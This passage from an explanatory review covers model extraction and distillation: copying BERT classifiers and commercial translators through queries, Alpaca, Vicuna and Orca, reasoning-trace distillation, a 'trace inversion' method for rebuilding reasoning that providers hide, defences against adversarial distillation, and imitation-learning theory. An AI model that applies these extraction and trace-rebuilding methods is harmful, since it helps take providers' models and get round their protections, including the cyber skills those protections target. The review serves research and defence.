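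*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which retested this attack, describes an attacker who doesn't know what the classifier is for or what its labels mean. But the attack tested there assumes that the service returns a probability for every class. According to a 2021 survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*, the copies in that retest were good when both the original and the copy had started from pretrained networks.

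Pretraining also made the text version of the attack work. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, fine-tuned BERT, a publicly released language model, for four tasks and then attacked the resulting models as an outsider would, without any of the original training examples. Some of their queries were random strings of words, and others came from Wikipedia.

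For tasks with two-part inputs, they added simple rules. One task asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For this, they made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three words at random. For questions about a passage, they drew random words from the passage, put a word like "what" in front and added a question mark, so the questions were nonsense even when the passage was real.

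| Task | Queries | Cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text | Agreement of the Wikipedia copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Questions about a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Yes/no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
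| Yes/no questions, more queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The third row gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between two answers. The sentiment copy is nearly as good as the original. The cheap yes/no copy is poor, given that always choosing the more common answer would score 62.1%. When Krishna and colleagues trained copies on only the winning labels, the copies lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the three classification tasks, so hiding the probabilities would have done little to protect these models.

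Nonsense queries worked largely because the student had already learned English in pretraining, so the queries only had to teach it the task. Krishna and colleagues tested this with a student that had no such pretraining. It scored 79.5 on the passage questions when trained on real questions with the original's answers, which shows that it was large enough to learn the task. When trained on nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored only 58.9, compared with 86.1 for the pretrained student.

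The original's answers to nonsense queries must also contain some information about the task. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the original that differed only in their random starting points, and sorted the nonsense queries by how often the five agreed. Copies trained on the high-agreement queries were much better. It's less clear what that information is. When people tried the questions on which all five versions agreed, they gave the models' answer only 22% or 23% of the time. They said they had looked for words that the question shared with the passage, which is probably part of what the models do too.

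These copies were still far from functionally equivalent to the original. On new nonsense questions of the kind they had trained on, their agreement with the original was only 59.2 for Wikipedia text and 50.5 for random words.

### Copying commercial translators

Translation is closer to what a chatbot does, since the output is free text. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied three commercial services that returned no probabilities. They sent each one about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a model from scratch on the German translations.

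| Service | BLEU, original | BLEU, copy | BLEU between copy and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 |

The last column compares the copy's translations with the service's own, which resembled each other far more than either resembled the human translations. The copies also scored within 0.9 BLEU of the originals on transcripts of talks, although they had trained on other kinds of text. For Nepali to English, a copy of Google's service trained with roughly two million queries scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for the original.

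Wallace and colleagues estimated that the German data could cost as little as $10 if a program scraped the services' free web demos for about 6,200 machine-hours on the cheapest cloud computers. This excludes the cost of training. At official prices, the same queries would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing.

The copies were similar enough to the real services to help find the services' errors. Wallace and colleagues searched the copies for inputs that caused errors, then tried those inputs on the services. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C.

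### Alpaca and Vicuna

In early 2023, just after Meta released the LLaMA family of base models to researchers, two groups applied the method to general-purpose assistants. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project, started from 175 instructions with answers, all written by people. It used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples in the same style for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

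Five of the student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is weak evidence of parity because the judges were few, they had built one of the models, and the test consisted of everyday requests such as writing emails. Taori and colleagues described the evaluation as preliminary and noted that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

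LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. Training cost around $300, and the answers were free because ChatGPT users had already posted them. LMSYS claimed more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but a footnote described the test as a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

The figure came from a test in which GPT-4 wrote 80 questions and scored the models' answers. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693, so Vicuna scored 92% of ChatGPT's total. But the scale makes weak models look good. In a separate comparison, the original LLaMA, which had no assistant training, got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers to mathematics and coding questions, the areas where Vicuna was weakest.

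### "The False Promise"

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether such models really came close to ChatGPT. They trained imitations on two sets of its answers. The broad set combined the 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues with about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. For the narrow set, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 short factual questions and their answers, following examples from Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia topics.

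The team varied the amount of broad data, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the base model, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. For 255 new prompts, about 70 paid crowd workers compared unlabeled answers from a student and from ChatGPT, and chose the better one or called it a tie. The team also tested the students on three benchmarks: Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

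The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More data soon stopped improving these ratings, though, and it did not improve the benchmark scores at all. Some of them fell below those of the untrained base model. The scores on Natural Questions show how much depended on the type of training data:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
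| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The narrow data therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap for the larger model, and the broad data widened it.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the high ratings by style. They compared students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts, and used a second answer from ChatGPT as a rough upper limit:

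| Measure | LLaMA | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

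In one example, ChatGPT and the student model each explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms. Both answers began with an overview, gave a list and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly right and the student's was entirely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have struggled to tell them apart. The team had also removed coding questions from the human test because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the ratings did not cover one of the skills the students had failed to improve.

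The paper attributes the failure to the base model. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, which uses perhaps a thousand times more data than the imitation did. On this view, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to bring out what it already knows. Fine-tuning may even do harm, because training a student on facts it doesn't already know trains it to state things confidently without knowing them.

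The Natural Questions scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer. The narrow training data had answers of a few words, in the same format as the test, while the broad data taught the student to write in paragraphs. Format could therefore explain some of the drop from 20 to 15 and some of the rise to 27. The paper attributes the drops to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The 6,000 generated questions seem unlikely to have covered most of the facts in the test, so the narrow data probably helped LLaMA retrieve facts it already had. That would fit the paper's view of fine-tuning, but it would mean that even the successful student copied little of ChatGPT's knowledge.

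Gudibande and colleagues left open whether larger and better datasets could give better results. They had collected data in fairly simple ways and had only fine-tuned on answers. They also thought that LLaMA 13B would need a dataset much closer in size to those used for pretraining to match ChatGPT broadly.

### Orca and what remains of the 2023 conclusions

Within weeks, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) responded with *Orca*, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. They told both models to explain their answers, for example step by step, and took the prompts from a large collection of existing language tasks. Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and matched ChatGPT's. It scored below ChatGPT on a collection of professional and academic exams, and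 well below GPT-4.

Orca refutes the idea that imitation can only transfer style, but it is weaker evidence against the rest of "The False Promise", which had predicted that broad imitation would need far more data, and more varied data. Orca used dozens of times as many examples as the earlier projects, a stronger teacher and richer answers, so its success does not show how much the explanations contributed.

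The conclusion about evaluation has held up best because it doesn't depend on any particular model. Raters who can't check an answer will still reward one that is confident and well organised, and GPT-4 showed the same tendency as the crowd workers when Gudibande and colleagues used it as a judge. A claim that a copy matches its teacher therefore needs to be tested on questions with checkable answers in the subjects it covers.

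The earlier work on sentiment and translation also supports the finding from the 2023 chatbots that narrow tasks are easier to copy. Researchers still train copies on a service's outputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses two extraction attacks that work this way, one of which is Knockoff Nets. That study doesn't involve language models, so it provides little evidence about how well a current chatbot's answers would transfer.

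For broad knowledge, the explanation has held up better than the scores. A few tens of thousands of answers can't contain all the knowledge in a large model. But the 2023 students started from LLaMA, and a base model that already has most of the teacher's knowledge needs less of it from the answers and benefits more from learning how to use what it has. Gudibande and colleagues expected this, writing that a group whose base model was as good as a competitor's could easily mimic the competitor's assistant without paying people to write examples. By that reasoning, answer-only imitation should have become more useful as open-weight base models improved, though testing this directly would require repeating the 2023 experiment on a current base model.

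Later results count most strongly against the pessimism about problem solving. Orca had already weakened it, and since 2025 developers have greatly improved student models' mathematics and coding by training them on reasoning traces. Those traces include the intermediate steps as well as the answer, so the gains don't show that final answers alone would have been enough.

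## What step-by-step reasoning adds to the copy

A student model trained only on final answers has to learn for itself how to get from each question to the answer. A reasoning trace gives it the intermediate steps as extra text to imitate. The trace shows how the teacher model split up the problem, what result it got for each part, how it checked the result, and where it switched approaches.

### One problem, three kinds of training data

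Suppose a shop sells single pens for $1 and packs of six for $4, and the question is how little 20 pens can cost. The teacher's output might reach the copier in three forms:

| What the copier receives | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer only | $14 |
| Summary and answer | I compared buying only packs with mixing packs and single pens. Mixing was cheaper. $14 |
| Full trace and answer | 20 ÷ 6 is a little over 3, so 4 packs. 4 × $4 = $16. But that is 24 pens, four too many. Try 3 packs: 18 pens for $12. Two single pens cost $2. $12 + $2 = $14, which is less than $16. Check: 18 + 2 = 20 pens. $14 |

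A student trained only on the answer learns to make "14" more likely after this question. Many wrong methods also give 14, such as subtracting the pack size from the number of pens. Enough similar problems would rule out this mistake, but the student would still have to infer the method from questions and answers, then apply it without writing out the steps.

The summary adds the useful idea of comparing two ways of buying, but it leaves out the arithmetic. A student model that imitates it may learn to mention a comparison without doing the calculation.

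The full trace turns one hard prediction into many easier ones. With $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for the steps of the trace and $y$ for the answer, the next-token loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(r_k \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_K)$$

Once "3 packs: 18 pens" is on the page, predicting that two more pens are needed is easy. The student gets the same benefit when it later solves problems on its own, because it can write out each result and build on it. Suppose it gets 20% of such problems right when it has to answer at once, but takes each of six written steps correctly 95% of the time. It gets all six right in $0.95^6$, or about 74%, of its attempts. The trace also includes a mistake and its correction, and a student that has seen many such corrections can learn to notice that 24 pens is too many.

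Step-by-step reasoning also adds to the copy when a model grades answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes copiers who ask a model to explain how it grades an answer instead of just collecting the grade. A student model can then imitate the grader's criteria, how it identifies errors and how it weighs different factors.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

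The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025. It had trained a large model, R1, with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples that it had curated with R1's help. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each student went through the data two or three times, with up to 32,768 tokens of context. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the students. It reported these scores on AIME 2024, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

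| Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 91.6% on MATH-500. The distilled model of the same size scored far higher on AIME, the harder test. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also summarises DeepSeek's results as showing that the distilled students beat its attempts to train smaller models directly.

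A small model that learns by trial and error can only reinforce solutions it finds. R1 had already found solutions to much harder problems, and the students' training budget doesn't include the cost of that search. This appeals to copiers because someone else has paid for the search. DeepSeek owned the teacher here, but The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* recounts OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek copied an OpenAI model to build R1.

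DeepSeek's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the traces from that of R1's answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) separated the two in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, using 10,000 problems from a public collection. They fine-tuned two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either on R1's answers alone or on its traces and answers. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

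| Student and training data | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen, R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, R1's traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Llama, no further training | 42.1% | 16.6% | 13.1% |
| Llama, R1's answers | 44.0% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Llama, R1's traces and answers | 59.6% | 23.8% | 9.8% |

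With the same problems and teacher, adding the traces raised Qwen's score on JEEBench by about 22 percentage points and Llama's on MATH500 by about 16. The traces barely improved Llama's programming score. Training on answers alone made Qwen worse on all three tests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's makers had already optimised it for MATH500, in which case further training could easily disturb what it had learned.

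### Why a thousand examples can be enough

Some student models have needed far fewer than 800,000 samples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,000 questions and kept 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. They collected reasoning traces for these from one of Google's Gemini models and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the questions and traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

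| Training data | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 26.7% |
| 1,000 examples, picked at random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 examples, selected | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so training on the full dataset rather than the selected thousand examples meant solving one more problem. The student solved two more when the team added "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it from finishing early, which often made it recheck its work.

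A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics, so the traces probably taught the base model when to use abilities it already had. The model was trained on a large amount of mathematics in pretraining and could already carry out most of the individual steps. It rarely combined them into a long attempt with checks and second tries, because little in its earlier training had rewarded that. Gudibande and colleagues gave a similar explanation for chatbots, except that those models learned a style instead of a skill.

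If this explanation is right, a thousand examples would do much less for a base model that was weak in the subject. More data can still help. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000, and their Qwen student's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% to 80.8%. On JEEBench it rose from 38.8% to 44.5%, with most of the gain coming by 10,000 examples. Their student had 7 billion parameters and their problems were not hand-picked, either of which could explain why it needed more examples than the s1 model.

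### Does the reasoning have to be right?

If a student model mainly learns from traces how to organise its work, errors in the traces should harm it less than disorder. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long traces, which raised its AIME 2024 score by 40 percentage points to 56.7%. A student trained on traces that ended in wrong answers scored only 3.2% lower than one trained on correct traces, but deleting steps or shuffling their order did much more harm.

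In the pen example, changing $12 + $2 = $14 to $12 + $2 = $15 would leave the plan intact, and a student that can already add would lose little. Putting the check before the calculation would teach the student to write steps that don't depend on each other. A trace with a wrong final answer may also be mostly right. The result therefore shows that students tolerate errors, but is weaker evidence of what would happen if every step were wrong.

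Developers who compete for the highest score still filter for correctness. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a contest in which more than 5,000 people tried to improve the same open model's performance on puzzles with a hidden rule. The winning team generated synthetic problems with traces written by solver programs, and many of the top teams checked and repaired traces before training on them. NVIDIA warns that a convincing trace can teach the wrong shortcut. This is a company's account rather than a controlled experiment, but it is consistent with Li and colleagues' result. A base model has already learned arithmetic, so it can tolerate arithmetic errors in the traces, but it hasn't learned the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle, so the trace has to supply the content as well as the structure.

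Traces with incorrect final answers may still be worth keeping. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) compares against a method called GLOW, which trains on traces with both correct and incorrect final answers. GLOW adjusts each example's weight based on how much the student's loss on it falls from one pass through the data to the next.

### When traces make a student worse

Small models often get less from long traces. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from them. They did better with shorter, simpler reasoning, and a mixture of long and short traces worked better than either kind alone. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student shows that a small model can benefit from long traces, but it started from a base model specialised in mathematics and trained on far more data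 than most copiers would collect.

Length is part of the difficulty. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens, and a student that imitates them has to keep track of its work for that long. In the NVIDIA contest, some traces contained the right logic but hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

A student can also learn to reason without learning to give an answer. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), researchers trained small models only on a teacher's reasoning about how to summarise court opinions. When asked for a summary, the students often kept reasoning instead. The researchers avoided this by pairing the teacher's reasoning with the ordinary request for a summary during training.

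Training on reasoning lowers a student's performance on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama student on reasoning for every subject, and it scored 20.7% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. When they removed the reasoning from the programming examples and left only the answers, it scored 51.2%, but its score on the longer problems in LiveCodeBench fell from 10.0% to 5.3%.

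### Rebuilding traces that the provider hides

R1's traces are public, but the companies with the most capable models usually show only a summary of theirs. Zhang and colleagues asked whether someone could copy a model without seeing its traces. Their method, trace inversion, trains a separate model to write a plausible trace that leads from a question to a known answer.

The team first collected 10,000 questions, along with the traces and answers of an open model whose traces are visible. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compress each trace into a summary, with instructions worded so that the summaries resembled those of GPT-5.4 mini, the OpenAI model they wanted to copy, in length and style. Then they fine-tuned another copy of Qwen to reproduce the full trace from the question, the summary and the answer.

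Next they sent 10,000 different questions to GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173.28, and gave its answers and summaries to the inversion model, which rebuilt the reasoning traces. Finally they trained a student to produce the rebuilt trace followed by GPT-5.4 mini's answer.

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare these traces with the real ones. The team could make the comparison for R1, using an inversion model that had learned only from a much weaker open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rebuilt traces averaged 4,972 tokens, or 81% of the length of R1's own. Their wording overlapped with R1's by 52.8 out of 100, on a score that ignores word order. Without the special training, Qwen wrote traces of about 1,000 tokens with an overlap of 35.4. These scores don't show that the rebuilt traces contain the same arguments as R1's, but a student model can learn from a different argument as long as it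 works.

These are the Qwen student's results with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, next to what it could have learned from the open models directly:

| Training data | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt traces, inversion model trained on R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
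| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Rebuilt traces, inversion model trained on the weak model | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |

The student model scored higher on every test when trained on the rebuilt traces than when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers. Training directly on the summaries made the student worse, perhaps because it learned to describe a solution instead of working one out. In the one GPT-5.4 mini summary that the paper prints, the model writes that it will "break down the steps clearly" but does none of the calculations.

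The gain from 68.4% to 76.0% on MATH500 overstates how much the student took from GPT-5.4 mini. The student scored 71.2% before any training, so it improved by 4.8 points. R1's freely available traces gave the same score as the rebuilt traces on JEEBench and a better one on LiveCodeBench. Llama also did better with R1's traces than with the rebuilt ones on MATH500 and JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so a copier with access to R1 gains little from rebuilding GPT-5.4 mini's traces.

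The rows for the weak model are more informative because they resemble the position of a copier whose best open model is far behind the target. Training on the rebuilt traces gave scores 10 points higher on MATH500 and 12 points higher on JEEBench than training on the weak model's own traces, so GPT-5.4 mini's outputs must have contributed something the weak model lacked. But the gains over the untrained student were only 2.0 and 3.3 points, and the programming score fell. The experiment shows that a copier can get useful training data from hidden reasoning, but it doesn't show a student coming close to the teacher, which scored 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench.

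Summaries helped but were not essential. The inversion model trained on R1 could work from GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone and still produce traces that brought Qwen to 71.8% on MATH500 and 41.6% on JEEBench.

When R1 was the target, the rebuilt traces sometimes worked better than the originals. In one setting, Qwen scored 74.1% on MATH500 with rebuilt traces and 72.2% with the originals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1's traces include dead ends, while an inversion model is given the answer and so writes a more direct solution. If so, backtracking is less valuable to a student model than it first appears. But the 1.9-point difference amounts to fewer than ten of the 500 problems, and on JEEBench the same Qwen student did much better with R1's originals, at 43.7% against 33.2%. The rebuilt traces also include some checking, such as the search for other possible solutions in the paper's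 example.

When the traces and the answers come from different models, it is hard to tell which produced a gain. *TraceForge* (2026), a follow-up, addresses this by keeping one model's answers fixed and changing only the source of the traces.

### What exact traces add when summaries are available

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a comparison that outsiders can't make because they don't have the real reasoning traces of OpenAI's models. The teacher worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI trained two students from the same pretrained model. One received what a customer sees: final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI wanted to know how much extra skill at cyberattacks the exact traces would transfer, even though the tasks were harmless.

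After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. The advantage shrank when OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the exact-trace student stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, meaning the computation spent when the finished model is used. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports a lead after both stages and doesn't mention the budget. It seems more likely that the lead after reinforcement learning held only at higher budgets, because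 the two news reports agree and are more specific.

An advantage may appear only at a large budget because a model that solves fewer problems on a single attempt may solve more when it can try many times. Suppose student A has a 60% chance per attempt on half of a set of tasks and can never solve the rest, while student B has a 20% chance on every task. On a single attempt, A succeeds on 30% of tasks and B on 20%. With ten attempts per task, A solves about 50% and B about 89%. If exact traces taught OpenAI's student more approaches, extra computation would give it more chances to find one that worked. However, OpenAI's larger budgets may have meant longer reasoning rather than more attempts, so this is only a possible explanation. It is also unclear how much distillation and reinforcement learning each contribute. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*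 notes that studies comparing the two as separate techniques have produced conflicting results.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about hiding traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that earlier tests of defences stopped too soon, because a real copier would continue with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, a student first trained on data that current APIs readily provide improved as much during reinforcement learning as one first trained on the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate traces.

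OpenAI is more optimistic, concluding from its own study that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber skills. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its result is compatible with much of what Javaheri and colleagues found. In both studies, reinforcement learning made up for most of what the copier couldn't see. Hiding the traces makes more work for the copier, who has to build tasks with checkable answers and pay for the additional training. That is a serious obstacle for a small group, but a much smaller one for a laboratory that already trains its own reasoning models.

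The advantage that remains at large budgets could still matter, because someone who wants a model to break into a well-defended network would probably let it run for a long time. This is the use that most worries OpenAI. The benefit also depends on the traces staying hidden, and The Indian Express reported that researchers recovered some from several companies' models in 2026, before the companies changed their APIs. Hiding the traces hurts customers whether or not the protection works. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and that a trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

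## Copying behaviour in long tasks

An agent that repairs a program or operates a computer may need dozens of actions to finish a task, and each action changes what it sees next. The most direct way to copy such an agent is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of an expert's action in each situation. Here the expert is the teacher model. A situation $s$ is everything that has happened so far: the task, the earlier actions and their results. Training looks for the student $\hat\pi$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over the situations that the expert met:

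$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{expert}}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

For a language model, $\ell$ is the same next-token loss as in fine-tuning on single answers, applied to every action in the trajectory.

### Why small errors can grow

Once the student works alone, the situations it meets depend on its own actions. If the teacher always opens the right file first, its trajectories contain no example of what to do after opening the wrong one. A student that opens the wrong file then has nothing to imitate and may well make another mistake.

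*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes programs that learned two video games by copying an expert and had trouble recovering from their mistakes. In a kart racing game, the program learned to steer from a human's laps but kept falling off the track. Training it on more laps didn't help, because the laps were all alike and showed little about how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the program sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle, because the expert it copied always jumped well before reaching one.

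Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already shown that the possible loss grows with the square of a task's length. Let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's average error rate in situations from the expert's own runs. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. Roughly, the student has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. The bound doesn't assume that anyone can recover from a mistake, and there are tasks where the loss really does grow this fast.

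Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a student on the expert's trajectories.
2. Let the student attempt the task and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain on everything and repeat.

The expert may also take some of the actions in early rounds, when the student would otherwise get stuck. For the best student from these rounds, the bound is

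$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single student could have achieved on the situations from all $N$ rounds, so it can be higher than $\epsilon$. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly with $uT$, and the learning method's average performance must approach that of the best fixed student. If a single mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

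With an error rate of 1% per step and $u=1$, the bounds give the following extra costs, leaving out DAgger's constant term. The last column makes a different assumption, that errors are independent and any one of them is fatal:

| Steps | Cloning bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | DAgger bound, $uT\epsilon$ | Runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

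At 100 steps the cloning bound is already uninformative, because a run of that length can't lose more than 100 steps anyway. The DAgger bound still limits the student's loss to about one step. A cloned student's actual loss can be well below its bound. Even if the first error ruined every later step, the average loss would be about 37 steps out of 100.

In the kart game, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track after 15 rounds.

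### When the horizon penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between cloning and DAgger is smaller than researchers had thought. The older analysis counts wrong actions, whereas language models train on the logarithmic loss. Suppose the student learns with this loss from $n$ trajectories of a deterministic expert, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies it could end up with. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

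$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is a reward instead of a cost, and $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. The formula doesn't include the number of steps.

The proof concerns whether the student and expert ever disagree during a whole run. Until they first disagree, they face the same situations, so it makes no difference which of them is acting. This doesn't contradict the table above, which holds the error rate at 1% per step however long the task is. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the student also learns more from longer demonstrations, and the guarantee is as good for 1,000-step runs as for 100-step runs. For 1,000-step runs, that would correspond to an error rate of about 0.1% per step, with about 37% of runs again free of errors.

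The conditions matter, though:

- The total reward must not grow with length. A task that pays 1 if solved and 0 otherwise qualifies. If every step earns its own reward, the bound grows in proportion to $T$.
- The student must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that a longer task doesn't mean more to learn.
- The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert, meaning that the student could in principle reproduce its behaviour exactly.
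- The expert must be deterministic. With a random one, the loss shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, and if every step earns a reward, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with $T^2$.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about $\Pi$, no method that queries the expert interactively can improve on these guarantees in general. In their experiments, the loss did not grow with task length for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did for a small language model closing nested brackets, because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

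For someone copying a commercial model, the third condition is the most doubtful. A student with 8 billion parameters may be unable to represent what a far larger teacher does, in which case the penalty for length can return. Foster and colleagues expect interaction with the expert to help in practice, depending on the problem.

### Agent trajectories as training data

*SWE-Next* (2026) describes the usual procedure for coding agents. Developers start with a collection of software projects that contain known problems. A strong model works on each problem inside a scaffold, and the developers log its trajectory. They then fine-tune a student model on selected trajectories and test it on projects outside the collection. *SWE-Next* used 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

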